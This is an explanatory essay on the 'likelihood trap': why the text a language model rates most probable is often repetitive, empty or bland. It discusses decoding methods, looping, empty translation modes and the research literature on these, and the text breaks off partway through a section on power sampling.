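# The likelihood trap: why the text a language model rates most probable is often bad

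## How language models produce text, and what happens when probability is maximized

A language model assigns a probability to every possible text. Over most of the range of probabilities, more probable texts are better, but the most probable texts are often repetitive, bland or empty.

Zhang, Duckworth and colleagues (2020) named this pattern the likelihood trap in *Trading Off Diversity and Quality in Natural Language Generation*. A year earlier, Holtzman, Buys and colleagues (2019) had shown in *The Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration* how bad the results get when software searches for the text a model rates most probable. The finding seems odd because developers train language models to give high probability to text that people wrote, so picking the most probable text sounds like a sensible way to get good writing.

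### How a model scores a text

Language models process and produce text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the start of a text, a model estimates the probability that each token in its vocabulary comes next. *Speech and Language Processing*, a standard textbook (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026), illustrates this with the opening "So long and thanks for" and a toy vocabulary of four words. The model assigns 0.44 to "all", 0.33 to "the", 0.15 to "your" and 0.08 to "that". After "all" is added to the text, the model computes new probabilities and assigns 0.77 to "the".

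To score a longer stretch, one multiplies. The probability that "all the" follows the opening is 0.44 × 0.77, or about 0.34. For a text of n tokens the rule is

P(x₁ … xₙ) = P(x₁) × P(x₂ | x₁) × … × P(xₙ | x₁ … xₙ₋₁)

where the vertical bar means "given". Nearly every factor is well below one, so the product soon becomes too small to handle comfortably, and researchers work with its logarithm instead. This is the log-likelihood. It is negative, and closer to zero for more probable texts. For "all the" it comes to −0.82 − 0.26 = −1.08.

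Each additional token lowers a text's log-likelihood, so a long text is usually less probable than a short one, however good it is. Perplexity corrects for length by taking the inverse of the text's probability and then the n-th root, where n is the number of tokens. It is lower for more predictable text. A perplexity of 12 means that, on average, each token was as hard for the model to predict as a choice among 12 equally probable tokens.

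Developers train a language model on enormous amounts of human text, adjusting it to give a higher probability to the token that actually came next. Training therefore raises the log-likelihood the model assigns to that text. Log-likelihood is also easy to compute, whereas human judgments of quality are slow and expensive to collect, which makes it a tempting proxy for quality.

### From probabilities to an actual text

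A table of probabilities isn't yet a text. Some procedure has to choose the tokens, and researchers call this step decoding.

One approach is maximization, which looks for the mode, the single most probable complete text. Checking every candidate is infeasible because a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows about 10⁹⁴ texts of twenty tokens, so practical methods approximate. The simplest is greedy decoding, which takes the most probable token at every step. It cannot undo a bad choice, as a University of Toronto (2026) lecture on translation points out.

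Greedy decoding can miss the most probable text, called the mode, even when the text is only two tokens long. Suppose the first token is either A, with probability 0.6, or B, with probability 0.4. After A, the probability is spread over several tokens, and the most probable one has only 0.4. After B, a single token has 0.9. Greedy decoding picks A and produces a text with probability 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24. The mode starts with B and has probability 0.4 × 0.9 = 0.36.

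Beam search is a partial remedy. At every step, it extends b partial texts and keeps the b most probable results, where b is the beam size. In the example, a beam size of two keeps both A and B and so finds the mode. A beam size of one is greedy decoding. Larger beams generally come closer to the mode, but they take more computation and still aren't guaranteed to find it.

The alternative is to draw tokens at random. Plain sampling (or pure or ancestral sampling) draws each token with the probability the model gives it, so "all" would follow "So long and thanks for" 44% of the time. Several popular methods make probable tokens even more likely to be drawn.

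Lowering the temperature smoothly shifts probability toward the highest-scoring tokens. A model computes a raw score u for each token and sets the probabilities in proportion to exp(u). Temperature sampling uses exp(u/t) instead. In Jurafsky and Martin's example, the probability of "all" rises from 0.44 at t = 1 to 0.59 at t = 0.5 and 0.95 at t = 0.1. As t approaches zero, the method becomes greedy decoding.

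Top-k sampling keeps only the k most probable tokens, rescales their probabilities to add up to one, and draws from those. No single k suits every context. Hundreds of nouns could reasonably follow "She opened the", and a small k excludes most of them. But after "the United States of", one token has nearly all the probability, so a large k lets in implausible tokens.

Holtzman and colleagues proposed nucleus sampling, or top-p, to fix this. It draws only from the smallest set of tokens whose probabilities add up to at least p, so the size of the set depends on the shape of the distribution. With p = 0.9 in the toy example, the set contains "all", "the" and "your", whose probabilities total 0.92, and excludes "that". If one token has a probability of 0.95, the set contains only that token.

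### What maximization did to GPT-2

Holtzman and colleagues compared these methods on GPT-2 Large, one of the larger versions of a model OpenAI announced in February 2019. They prompted it with openings of up to 40 tokens from web documents held out of the training data, and analyzed 5,000 generated passages of up to 200 tokens.

In their best-known example, Holtzman and colleagues had GPT-2 continue a made-up news item about unicorns in the Andes that speak perfect English. Beam search with a beam width of 32 began plausibly, with a study in a scientific journal by researchers from the Universidad Nacional Autónoma de México, but then repeated the university's name over and over. Plain sampling from the same opening turned the unicorns into cattle called "Bolivian Cavalleros" who say "Lunch, marge." With beam widths of 64 or more, GPT-2 Large and the larger GPT-2 XL tended to stop right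 after the opening. Holtzman and colleagues call such failures "degeneration", meaning output that is bland, incoherent or stuck in a loop.

The measurements show how much each method's text differs from human writing. The table gives perplexities under GPT-2. A passage counts as repetitive if it ends with the same phrase at least three times in a row.

| Source of the text | Perplexity | Repetitive passages |
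|---|---|---|
| Human writers | 12.38 | 0.28% |
| Greedy decoding | 1.50 | 73.66% |
| Beam search, b = 16 | 1.48 | 28.94% |
| Plain sampling | 22.73 | 0.22% |
| Nucleus sampling, p = 0.95 | 13.13 | 0.36% |

Greedy decoding and beam search produced text with a perplexity of about 1.5, which is to say that there was hardly a surprise anywhere in it. Human text was nowhere near that predictable. This disposes of one easy excuse, that beam search is a sloppy search and had simply missed some good text with an even higher probability. Perhaps it had missed something. But the human passages weren't it, since GPT-2 gave them a much lower probability per token than it gave the loops. (Holtzman and colleagues conjecture that the gap is intrinsic to human language.)

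The last column shows much less repetition with beam search than with greedy decoding, but Holtzman and colleagues attribute most of the reduction to the shorter passages that wider beams produce.

They also found why loops rarely end once they start. When they gave GPT-2 the same phrase repeatedly, the probability of another repetition rose each time. This held for the vast majority of phrases they tried, including randomly chosen ones. So once a decoder that maximizes probability has repeated a phrase a few times, it keeps repeating it.

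Plain sampling fails in the opposite way. It rarely loops, but its text has a perplexity of 22.73, nearly twice that of human text. Holtzman and colleagues attribute this to an "unreliable tail" of tens of thousands of tokens, each with a tiny probability, to which the model assigns too much probability in total. If the tail holds 5% of the probability at each step, a 200-token passage will contain about ten tokens from it. Each odd token becomes part of the context for everything after it, so the text drifts further from what a person would write.

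Nucleus sampling cuts that tail off. It came closest to human perplexity of the methods compared, but this is weak evidence on its own, because one can tune p until the perplexities match. HUSE is a better test. It combines human judgments with model probabilities to measure how well a classifier can tell generated text from human text. Nucleus sampling scored 0.97 and plain sampling 0.67, where higher is better. Top-k sampling with a large k of 640 scored 0.94, so nucleus sampling's advantage over a well-tuned alternative was small. The comparison has no HUSE score for greedy decoding or beam search, so the paper's case against maximization rests on the statistics and the sample texts, which are hard to dispute.

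### The rating curve

Machine translation researchers had already encountered a version of this problem. Widening the beam improved translations up to a point, then lowered their scores on BLEU, an automatic measure of overlap with human reference translations. Exact search later had similar problems, and researchers found the same pattern in image captioning. This work concerned text near the top of the probability scale. Zhang and colleagues wanted to see how human judgments of quality varied across the whole scale.

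They used the 774-million-parameter GPT-2, the same model Holtzman and colleagues used. Each prompt was the first 20 words of a news article, and each continuation was 30 tokens long. They picked 100 continuations that covered a wide range of log-likelihoods and had crowdworkers rate them on a five-point scale from "Terrible" to "High Quality". Average ratings rose with log-likelihood up to −58.09 and fell beyond that point.

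One of the prompts, about the Atlanta Falcons' 4–0 start to the season under a new coach, breaks off at "Quarterback Matt Ryan has the". A continuation with a log-likelihood of −74 mentions the "team afloat", then moves to one of its cornerbacks, and reads like passable sports journalism. A more probable one, at −14, puts the "team in the thick of the NFC South race" and then repeats the prompt word for word. Zhang, Duckworth and colleagues (2021), in the published version of the same paper, list the least probable continuation, at −177, which is incoherent.

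Differences in log-likelihood are easy to underestimate. The gap of 60 between the two football continuations means GPT-2 gave the copied one roughly 10²⁶ times the probability of the sensible one.

Since all the continuations have 30 tokens, we can convert these figures to perplexities (assuming natural logarithms) and compare them with the earlier table. The sensible continuation has a perplexity of about 11.8, close to human text, while the repetitive one is at 1.6, close to greedy decoding. The curve peaks at about 6.9, so raters seem to have preferred text that was somewhat more predictable than the average web page but far less predictable than the text that maximization produces. The two experiments used different prompts and lengths, so the comparison is rough.

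The fixed length of 30 tokens is the best feature of the design. Short texts are more probable, so a search for the most probable text of any length may end early, as happened when GPT-2 used wide beams. Because every continuation had the same length, early endings can't explain why quality still dropped among the most probable ones.

The study has other limitations. It tested one model, which is tiny by today's standards. The peak of −58.09 can't be applied to other prompts, because for some prompts almost none of GPT-2's samples were that probable, while for others nearly half were. The ratings are also noisy. Zhang and colleagues used only workers who passed an exam, about a quarter of the 550 candidates, but the raters still often disagreed. When they chose the better of two continuations in a separate set of tasks, their agreement had a Fleiss's kappa of 0.1964, where 0 is chance and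 1 is perfect agreement. Averaging helps, but each point on the curve averages just five continuations. A rerun with a second pool of raters gave the same ranking of decoding methods but didn't retest the curve. The curve's general shape is believable, partly because it fits what Holtzman and colleagues saw, but the exact location of the peak deserves little weight.

In a larger part of the study, with over 38,000 paired ratings, plain sampling came last, behind even greedy decoding (top-k with k = 1). Thirty tokens may be too short for repetitive loops to hurt quality as much as they do in longer text. At that length, raters disliked gibberish more than dull text.

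Zhang and colleagues say outright that they didn't examine what causes the trap.

### Later models

More recent measurements also show that maximization produces poor text, but they fit the curve relating likelihood to quality less neatly. *The Truncation Blind Spot* (2026) uses 300 human ratings on a five-point scale. Beam search had the lowest average of the methods, 2.00, compared with 3.26 for human text.

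*LLMs Exhibit Significantly Lower Uncertainty in Creative Writing Than Professional Writers* (2026) tested directly for the hump, a rise in quality followed by a fall. In stories by human authors, the hump appeared in 34% of model-dataset pairs, and on one story dataset it appeared for 79% of models. Quality peaked at an unusually high level of unpredictability, about two standard deviations above the mean. The hump is therefore present in some settings and absent in many, and its peak seems to depend on the kind of writing, with fiction peaking at a higher level of unpredictability than the news continuations did.

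Language models still get stuck in loops. In *Wait, Wait, Wait... Why Do Reasoning Models Loop?*, Pipis, Garg and colleagues (2025) gave competition mathematics problems to open reasoning models, which write out long chains of working before they answer. They counted a response as looping if it contained the same run of 30 tokens at least 20 times. Every reasoning model they tested looped at low temperature. Larger models looped less, with rates within one family of 76% for the smallest model and 37% for the largest. Some models had much lower rates, such as QwQ-32B at 4%, and several instruction-following models that don't write out long working also looped little. The tendency evidently varies a lot with how developers build and train a model.

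Companies now steer customers away from maximizing probability. Google's *Gemini 3 Developer Guide* strongly recommends leaving the temperature at 1.0 and warns that lower values may cause looping or worse performance. From Gemini 3.6 Flash on, Google ignores the temperature, top-p and top-k settings. Anthropic's *Migration guide* says that Claude Opus 5 rejects requests that change these settings from their defaults. AWS's *Claude Fable 5* page says that the model accepts a temperature of 1.0 and a top-p no lower than 0.99. Unless the companies exclude the least likely tokens internally, those settings are very close to plain sampling, the method that produced GPT-2's text about "Bolivian Cavalleros".

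## The case that models, training and data are at fault

A good model of human writing wouldn't give its highest probability to text that nobody would write. If GPT-2 gives an endlessly repeated university name a higher probability than any sensible continuation, there is a fault in the model, its training, or the text it learned from. On this view, maximizing probability is a sound procedure applied to bad estimates, and the most probable text should get better as models improve.

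Translation is a good place to test this because the source sentence narrows down what counts as a good output, and an empty output is never a good translation.

### The empty translation

When wide beams gave bad translations, researchers couldn't be sure whether the search or the model was at fault, because they had no way to find the mode, the translation the model rates most probable. Stahlberg and Byrne (2019) introduced a way to find it in *On NMT Search Errors and Model Errors*. Their method works because each additional token lowers a text's log-likelihood, so the score of a partial translation can only fall as it gets longer.

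Suppose beam search has found a complete translation with a log-likelihood of −10. The exact search then builds translations token by token, following one branch to its end before trying another. If a partial translation drops below −10, the search abandons it and all its continuations, because adding tokens can never raise the log-likelihood. If the search finds a complete translation that scores −9, the cutoff rises to −9. When no branches remain, the best translation found is certainly the mode.

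Stahlberg and Byrne ran this search on 2,169 English news sentences, using a model that translates into German. Higher is better on BLEU, the overlap score.

| Search method | BLEU | Sentences where it missed the mode | Empty translations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy decoding | 29.3 | 73.6% | 0% |
| Beam search, b = 10 | 30.3 | 57.7% | 0% |
| Exact search | 2.1 | 0% | 51.8% |

For more than half the sentences, the model's most probable translation was empty, which Stahlberg and Byrne call a "massive failure" of the models. Beam search did well only because it usually missed the most probable translation.

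Some of their other results support that diagnosis. With a larger and more carefully tuned model, the most probable translation was empty for 25.8% of sentences, about half as many. The problem also seems to be mostly length. On the 48% of sentences where the computation was feasible, they forced exact search to match the length of beam search's translation, and both methods scored 37.0. So among translations of a reasonable length, the most probable one was as good as beam search's. Setting a minimum length wasn't enough. When they required at least a quarter of the source's length, many translations were still only 30% to 50% as long as the source.

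For source sentences longer than 40 tokens, the mode was almost always empty. This fits the explanation less well, because it would be odd for a model to learn that the right translation of a long sentence is an empty one.

### How a loop keeps going

Loops have a different mechanism. Holtzman and colleagues found that in GPT-2, each repetition of a phrase makes another repetition more probable. This is probably because text in the training data that has begun to repeat itself, such as a chorus or spam, often continues to do so.

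Bayes' rule gives the same rise, although the rise looks like a malfunction. Suppose about one text in 10,000 is a loop, a loop repeats its phrase 99% of the time, and ordinary text does so 1% of the time. Each repeat then multiplies the odds that the text is a loop by 99.

| Repeats so far | Odds that the text is a loop | Probability of another repeat |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 to 10,000 | 1% |
| 1 | about 1 to 100 | 2% |
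| 2 | about 1 to 1 | 50% |
| 3 | about 97 to 1 | 98% |

A person who had just read the same sentence four times would also expect a fifth. On this account, the model's prediction is correct given the odd text before it. A human writer would rarely have produced that text, so the error must be in the first step or two.

A more thorough search may still take that first step, even though the first repeat has a probability of only 1%, because almost any single new sentence is far less probable. At a perplexity of 12, roughly that of human text under GPT-2, a typical ten-token sentence has a probability of about 1 in 62 billion. New sentences hold 99% of the probability between them, but it is spread over so many that hardly any one comes close to the repeat. Later repeats barely lower the probability of the whole text, while each new sentence lowers it greatly. A loop can therefore be the most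 probable long text even when all of the model's estimates are reasonable, which is a serious problem for the view that a good model's most probable text is good.

### Where current models go wrong

There is still good evidence that models make mistakes, and some of the best comes from reasoning models. Pipis and colleagues compared a small student model, OpenThinker3-1.5B, with QwQ-32B, the larger teacher model whose outputs it learned from. Under greedy decoding, the student looped in 30% of its responses and the teacher in 4%. The correct distribution is known here, at least in principle, because it is the teacher's. A student that had learned it correctly would loop about as often as the teacher, so this one clearly did not. The student also looped far more on hard problems (51%) than on easy ones (13%).

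They explain this with simple arithmetic. Suppose at some point in a solution the teacher takes the right next step 70% of the time and starts over 30% of the time. Starting over is easy to learn, but the right step is hard, and the student can't tell it from four wrong ones. Training therefore rewards the student for spreading the 70% evenly across the five steps, at 14% each. Starting over, still at 30%, becomes the most probable single move, so greedy decoding always picks it.

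To check that this happens in practice, Pipis and colleagues trained a small model to find its way through a graph with five branches, using the same 70/30 split. With greedy decoding, the model reached the goal 5.48% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing a branch at random. On an easier graph with shorter branches, it hardly looped. A higher temperature stopped the loops but didn't correct the underlying error. In a version where the training examples also explored wrong branches, the model's routes at a temperature of 1 averaged 67.4 tokens, while a perfect learner would have needed 24.6.

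They also used the same graph to test the feedback effect, replacing just 0.1% of the training examples with routes that only looped. In the resulting model, the probability of starting over climbed toward 1 as a loop went on, whereas without those examples it stayed roughly constant. The Bayesian account predicts this difference, because a model that has never seen a loop has no basis for treating repetition as evidence of one.

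Developers usually recommend temperatures of 0.6 to 1 for reasoning models, partly to avoid loops, according to *Thinking effort aligns between humans and reasoning models in abductive reasoning* (2026). Models that transcribe scanned documents also get stuck in loops. *DharmaOCR* (Cardoso, Oliveira and colleagues, 2026) tested such models on 496 pages in Brazilian Portuguese and counted an output as degenerate if it repeated itself until it hit the length limit. Among open models without further training, the rate was 0.6% for the best, 5.65% for Qwen3-VL-8B, 21.98% for DeepSeek-OCR and 33.96% for a small Gemma model. One looping request can nearly double the computing time for a whole set of requests.

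A scanned page has essentially one correct transcription, so these failures are hard to explain by probability being spread over billions of good alternatives, as it is in a story. However, the paper comes from a company presenting its own models, and it reports no loop rates for the commercial models in the comparison, such as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4. Most of the evidence for looping in 2025 and 2026 comes from open models, many of them small.

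### Changing the training

If training causes the problem, different training should help. Welleck, Kulikov and colleagues (2019), in *Neural Text Degeneration with Unlikelihood Training*, argued that the standard objective is at fault. It rewards a model for giving the correct token a high probability but depends little on which token ranks first, even though greedy decoding uses only that token. It also trains the model only to continue human text, not text the model itself has generated.

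Their remedy adds a penalty of −log(1 − P(c)) to the training loss for each token c that has already appeared in the context and isn't the correct next one. The penalty grows quickly as P(c) approaches 1. In a second stage, the model generates its own continuations, and training penalizes any token that belongs to a repeated phrase.

They tried this on a model trained on Wikipedia articles. The share of duplicate four-word sequences fell from 44.2% to 5.8% with greedy decoding and from 52.3% to 1.3% with beam search, compared with 0.6% in human text. Perplexity rose only slightly, from 25.64 to 26.72. Crowdworkers preferred the new model's beam search output to the old model's 82% of the time. They preferred it to nucleus sampling from the old model 59% of the time, which wasn't statistically significant, although a smaller group of language researchers preferred it 83% of the time.

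Two models can therefore predict text about equally well and still rank very different texts as most probable. This is a strong reason to blame the training objective. But a penalty on repetition would reduce repetition whatever had caused it, so its success doesn't show that the objective was the cause.

Welleck and colleagues also pointed out that the ordinary model's top choice was a word from the preceding 128 words 62% of the time, whereas the actual next word had appeared there only 49% of the time. This gap is weaker evidence against the model than it seems, because even a perfect model's top choices would favor common words. A word only slightly more likely than the alternatives would be chosen every time. Ott, Auli and colleagues (2018), in *Analyzing Uncertainty in Neural Machine Translation*, demonstrated the effect by replacing certain words in the training data with one of two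 variants at a fixed rate. Sampling from the trained model reproduced the rate closely, but beam search greatly overused the more common variant.

In *The Hyperfitting Phenomenon*, Carlsson, Liu and colleagues (2025) deliberately overfitted trained language models. They trained each one 20 times over on the same 2,000 passages of fiction, until it predicted them almost perfectly. Textbooks warn against this because it ruins predictions on other text. The models then continued 300 openings from Wikipedia, fiction and BBC News, and people compared each continuation with the original. The table shows how often people rated the model's text at least as good, for passages of 256 tokens.

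| Model | Original, greedy | Original, top-p | Overfitted, greedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| TinyLlama (1.1B) | 4.9% | 21.1% | 34.3% |
| DeepSeek (7B) | 17.1% | 35.6% | 45.2% |
| Llama 3.1 (8B) | 25.6% | 38.5% | 42.9% |

Greedy decoding, which had produced the loops, now beat top-p sampling. Fewer than 2% of the models' texts shared a run of more than ten tokens with the training passages, so the models weren't simply reciting them. The advantage depends on length, and at 128 tokens the two larger models only matched top-p. The top-p baseline was also rather cautious, with a temperature of 0.7 and a limit of 50 candidate tokens at each step.

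Hyperfitting shows that these models already had the ability to write decent text greedily, but ordinary training had not brought it out. Hyperfitting also raised the perplexity of human text under Llama 3.1 from 13.1 to 103, so by the usual standard the overfitted model is a much worse model of human writing, even though its greedy output is better. Anyone who attributes bad modes to inaccurate probabilities has to explain why making the probabilities less accurate helped.

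(Carlsson and colleagues also found that an image model produces repetitive patterns under greedy decoding. They take this as strong evidence that loops don't come from the repetitiveness of natural language. Pictures contain plenty of repetition too, so the inference seems weak.)

Developers now train models directly against looping. Cardoso and colleagues gave their document models pairs of outputs, using a looping output as the example to avoid wherever possible. Their headline figure, an 87.6% reduction, is a drop from eight looping pages to one. The Gemma result is more convincing because looping pages fell from about 80 to 20. Ordinary fine-tuning on correct transcriptions had mixed effects, and it raised one small Qwen model's looping rate from 0.6% to 3.2%. *HunyuanOCR-1.5* (2026) describes another document reader, which receives no reward in training for any output that ends in a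 repeated fragment.

### A little noise in the data

The last possible cause is the training text. Ott and colleagues found that in 1.1% to 2.0% of the sentence pairs in two standard translation datasets, the translation was largely a copy of the source. To measure the effect, they replaced some translations in a clean English–German dataset with copies. With 1% copies, the BLEU score for a beam size of 20 fell by 3.3 points. With 10%, scores more than halved for every beam size except 1 (greedy decoding).

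Wide beams do worst because of how a copy's probability builds up. The first copied word is improbable, since copies are rare. After about three words, the model is nearly certain that it is copying, and each further word barely lowers the copy's total probability. A narrow beam discards the copy at the first word, but a wide beam keeps it long enough for it to overtake the real translations. Probability builds up in the same way in a loop. On the clean dataset, wider beams improved the translations.

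Ott and colleagues were cautious about this result, which seems to support the view that something is broken and that developers can fix it. They noted that even a model that matched the data perfectly would return a copy of the source sentence if no single good translation were as common as copying.

Yoshida, Goyal and Gimpel (2023), in *MAP's not dead yet*, turned this remark into a general argument. If 0.1% of the outputs in the training data are empty and the other 99.9% are spread evenly over a million good sentences, a perfect model gives the empty output a probability of 1 in 1,000 and each good sentence about 1 in a million. The empty output is then about 1,000 times as probable as any one good sentence. Plain sampling would still produce it only about once in 1,000 tries, so the model works well except that its mode, the single most probable output, is empty.

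Whether the mode is good depends on how many good outputs there are. If there were only 500, each would have a probability of about 0.2% and the mode would be a good sentence. Yoshida and colleagues make the same comparison for noise that consists of ten bad outputs. For a simple sentence with 20 good translations, the noise can make up almost a third of the data before a bad output becomes the mode. For a scientific abstract with 2¹⁰⁰ good versions, the limit is about 8 parts in 10³⁰, which no one will ever achieve by cleaning a dataset.

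Other kinds of noise have the opposite effect. If writers misspelled one word in ten at random, a sampled 100-word story would contain about ten errors, but the mode would contain none, because the correct spelling of each word would still be the most probable. Maximization is vulnerable to errors that always take the same form, such as silence, copying and repetition.

The argument also explains the trouble Stahlberg and Byrne found with long sentences. In a Chinese–English translation model, Yoshida and colleagues found that the probability of an empty translation falls as the source gets longer, even though the mode is empty more often. This happens because the number of acceptable translations grows faster than the probability of an empty one shrinks.

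They also found the exact modes of the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA model for 1,000 prompts, and 70.7% were empty. The share fell to 16% and 7.7% in two versions that developers had fine-tuned on complete answers, so cleaner data does help. The prompts where LLaMA's mode wasn't empty were mostly factual questions with a single answer, as the argument predicts.

If only a few bad outputs are more probable than the many good ones, removing them should leave a good output as the mode. Yoshida and colleagues tested this by searching for the most probable text of a given length. For a Chinese headline about a bombing in Thailand, the overall mode was an empty translation, with a log-likelihood of −7.91, or about 1 in 2,700. The most probable translation of 12 tokens was "The bombing of the Thai tourist zone killed four people", at −9.60, or about 1 in 15,000. (Both probabilities are tiny, which is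 one reason the translation researchers Bryan Eikema and Wilker Aziz object to judging a model by its mode.) In both translation and short stories, almost all the modes of sufficient length were fluent.

Exact search took too much computation beyond 12 tokens, which is too short for most loops to develop. Zhang and colleagues had fixed the length at 30 tokens, and the most probable continuations were still bad, partly because GPT-2 copied the prompt. For LLaMA, Yoshida and colleagues therefore used a classifier to steer beam search away from bad outputs of every kind. Human raters preferred the steered output 55.0% of the time and ordinary beam search 30.5%, and the rest were ties. But the classifier had learned from a reward model, a system trained to score the quality of answers, so it steered toward quality as well as away from degeneration. Yoshida and colleagues acknowledge this and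 call the experiment suggestive. The more outputs such a filter has to exclude, the more the choice depends on the filter rather than on probability, and the weaker the evidence about whether high probability is worth pursuing.

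## The case that the most probable text is the wrong target

Yoshida and colleagues argued that even when a model is perfectly accurate, its most probable output can be empty. Perhaps, then, language models describe language fairly well, and the mistake is to look for their single most probable text.

### A biased coin

If a coin lands heads 60% of the time, the most probable sequence of 100 flips is all heads, because heads is more likely on every flip. The probability of that sequence is 0.6¹⁰⁰, or about 6.5 × 10⁻²³. Someone who completed a run of 100 flips every second would expect to wait about 35,000 times the age of the universe to see it.

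Any one sequence with 60 heads and 40 tails is even less probable than 100 heads, by a factor of about 11 million. But there are about 1.4 × 10²⁸ such sequences and only one with 100 heads. About 8% of runs of 100 flips have exactly 60 heads, and about 97% have between 50 and 70.

Information theorists call this big middle group the typical set. A sequence belongs to it if its log-probability per flip is close to the average, which for this coin is −0.67. (Without the minus sign, this average is the coin's entropy.) A sequence with 60 heads matches the average exactly. A run of 100 heads averages −0.51 per flip, so it is too probable to be typical.

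Text is similar, except that there are thousands of possible tokens at each step instead of two sides of a coin. GPT-2's loops resemble the run of 100 heads because each token is highly probable, yet people hardly ever write the resulting text. The comparison isn't exact, because coin flips are independent, whereas each repetition in a text makes the next one more probable. But it shows why bad text at the mode is weak evidence that the model itself is bad.

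### What translation models learn

Eikema and Aziz (2020), in *Is MAP Decoding All You Need?*, made this case about machine translation. They trained models to translate German, Sinhala and Nepali to and from English. They had about 5.9 million sentence pairs for German but very few for Sinhala and Nepali, which researchers call low-resource languages. They compared plain samples from each model with beam search output and human translations.

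The models' samples mostly resembled human translations, which suggests that the models had not learned badly. On held-out sentences, the samples were about the right length, while beam search translations were usually too short. In nearly all cases, the samples were also closer than beam search translations to the training data in their choice of words, word pairs and word order. The search therefore caused at least some of the shortness that researchers had often blamed on the models.

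Eikema and Aziz also sampled 1,000 translations of each sentence and added up the probabilities of the distinct ones. On the held-out sentences, these covered an average of 16.4% to 57.8% of the total probability, depending on the language pair. On separate test data, they covered only 6.9% to 9.1% for English and German, and 0.2% to 0.9% for the low-resource pairs. In three of the four low-resource directions, all 1,000 samples were different for about 85% of test sentences.

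The 1,000 samples included beam search's translation for just under half of the English–German test sentences and for 4.8% to 8.4% of the low-resource ones. The empty translation was even rarer. It never appeared for most sentences, and for the rest it appeared about 1.2 times in 1,000 samples on average. So plain sampling almost never produces the empty translation, even though exact search often ranks it first.

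A flat distribution can also be a sign of a weak model. A sentence may have thousands of acceptable translations, but a model trained on little Nepali will also spread its probability widely because it can't determine what the sentence means. This probably explains much of the very low coverage on the low-resource test data.

### Choosing a representative translation

If the mode is a poor summary of the distribution, a decoder should use more of the distribution. Eikema and Aziz revived an older method called minimum Bayes risk decoding, or MBR, which picks the candidate most similar, on average, to the model's other samples. For samples y₁ … y_S and a similarity score u, it chooses the candidate h with the highest value of

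(1/S) × [u(y₁, h) + … + u(y_S, h)]

Suppose the samples for one sentence are "The talks failed", "The talks collapsed", "The negotiations failed" and an empty translation, and we measure the similarity of two translations by the share of words that match in the same position. "The talks failed" shares two words out of three with each of the other sentences and none with the empty translation, for an average of 0.44. The other two sentences average 0.33, and the empty translation gets 0. MBR therefore picks "The talks failed", even if the empty translation is slightly more probable under the model than any of the sentences.

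Eikema and Aziz tried this with 30 samples per sentence. They used METEOR, an automatic measure of overlap between translations (higher is better), both to compute the similarity score and to grade the results against human references. The last column shows the score a perfect chooser with access to the reference could have got from the same 30 samples.

| Languages and data | Beam search | One random sample | MBR | Best of 30 |
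|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low-resource, training domain | 32.6 | 29.5 | 34.0 | 39.1 |
| Low-resource, test domain | 24.3 | 21.8 | 26.0 | 28.9 |
| High-resource, training domain | 23.1 | 18.6 | 22.7 | 26.0 |
| High-resource, test domain | 37.1 | 23.6 | 34.4 | 38.3 |

MBR did better than beam search on the low-resource pairs and worse between English and German. It had the advantage of choosing translations by the same measure that graded them. But it used only 30 samples, and beam search had a tuned beam size and length penalty.

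The column of random samples suggests that the models themselves are flawed. Samples from a very accurate model would be about as good as human translations, but a single sample scored below beam search in every row, and by 13.5 points in the last. METEOR may exaggerate the gap, since it penalizes good translations that use different words from the reference, but this penalty seems unlikely to account for all of it.

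### Why the mode would be bad

The argument so far relies on rarity, which explains why sampling misses the mode but not why the mode is bad. A run of 100 heads is rare, but someone who wins a dollar for every head would be delighted with it. Any particular good translation of a long sentence is also very rare. Aboulalaâ (2026), in *The Probabilistic Structure of Large Language Models*, therefore treats the two questions separately. Yoshida and colleagues found fluent modes among texts of fixed length, which shows that a text can be the most probable of its kind and still be good.

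Eikema and Aziz give a stronger argument against the mode than its rarity. They point out that maximization is a special case of minimum Bayes risk (MBR) decoding in which similarity is 1 for an exact match and 0 for anything else. By that standard, "The talks collapsed" is no closer to "The talks failed" than an empty output is. This rule makes sense for a question with one right answer, such as which animal is in a photograph, but it makes little sense for translation, where good outputs share their meaning but not their exact words. The mode is the exact wording with the highest probability, which gives empty outputs, copies and loops an advantage unrelated to quality.

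Holtzman and colleagues suggest another reason, which would apply even without such outputs. They cite the philosopher Paul Grice's maxims of conversation, under which people avoid stating the obvious. If so, good writing repeatedly departs from the most predictable next word, because text made only of such words would tell the reader nothing. They conclude that larger models trained to predict one word at a time are unlikely to solve the problem.

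I would expect a model trained on human writing to learn that people avoid the obvious, and to give obvious remarks a lower probability.

Multiplying the probabilities of successive words can represent any distribution over texts, so the word-by-word format is no obstacle in principle. The part of the conjecture that still holds is Yoshida and colleagues' point that there are far more informative things to say than obvious ones.

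Meister, Wiher and colleagues (2022) made the idea testable in *On the probability-quality paradox in language generation*. They measured a text's information as its negative log-likelihood, so less probable texts carry more information. They hypothesized that people like texts whose information is close to the model's average, or entropy. Under this hypothesis, texts with much less information are dull and those with much more are hard to follow. This would explain why the ratings in Zhang and colleagues' study rose and then fell.

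Meister and colleagues had a version of GPT-2 write stories and BART summarize news articles, using a range of decoding methods. Five people rated each of 200 texts per method and task. The researchers estimated the entropy for each prompt from 100 plain samples. For stories, the information content of human texts and the best-rated model texts clustered around the entropy, while that of the worst-rated texts tended to fall far below it. Texts within one standard deviation of the entropy got significantly higher ratings than texts outside it (p < 0.001), and the pattern held after adjusting for length.

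This is decent evidence that very probable text is bad, but weaker evidence that typical information makes text good. Plain samples have typical information almost by definition, since they are what the entropy is an average of. Yet raters in Zhang and colleagues' study put GPT-2's plain samples last. Having about the right amount of information may be necessary for good prose, but it clearly isn't enough. (Meister and colleagues also note that the formal theory of typical sets doesn't strictly apply to language models, so it serves here as an analogy.)

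### Where probability does track quality

If predictable text is bad because it is uninformative, predictability should do less harm when a text has to be correct rather than interesting. Mathematics problems are one such case, and favoring probable text does help there.

Karan and Du (2025), in *Reasoning with Sampling*, raised the probability of each complete text to a power α and rescaled the results to add up to one. With α = 1 this is plain sampling, and as α grows the samples concentrate on the most probable text. They mostly used α = 4.

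This differs from lowering the temperature, which sharpens each token's probabilities separately. In the earlier two-token example, A has a probability of 0.6 and B has 0.4, but B leads to the most probable text. Suppose the tokens after A have probabilities of 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3, and those after B have 0.9 and 0.1. A temperature of 1/4 picks A 84% of the time. Sharpening whole texts with α = 4 picks B 76% of the time, because it also factors in the probabilities of the tokens that follow.

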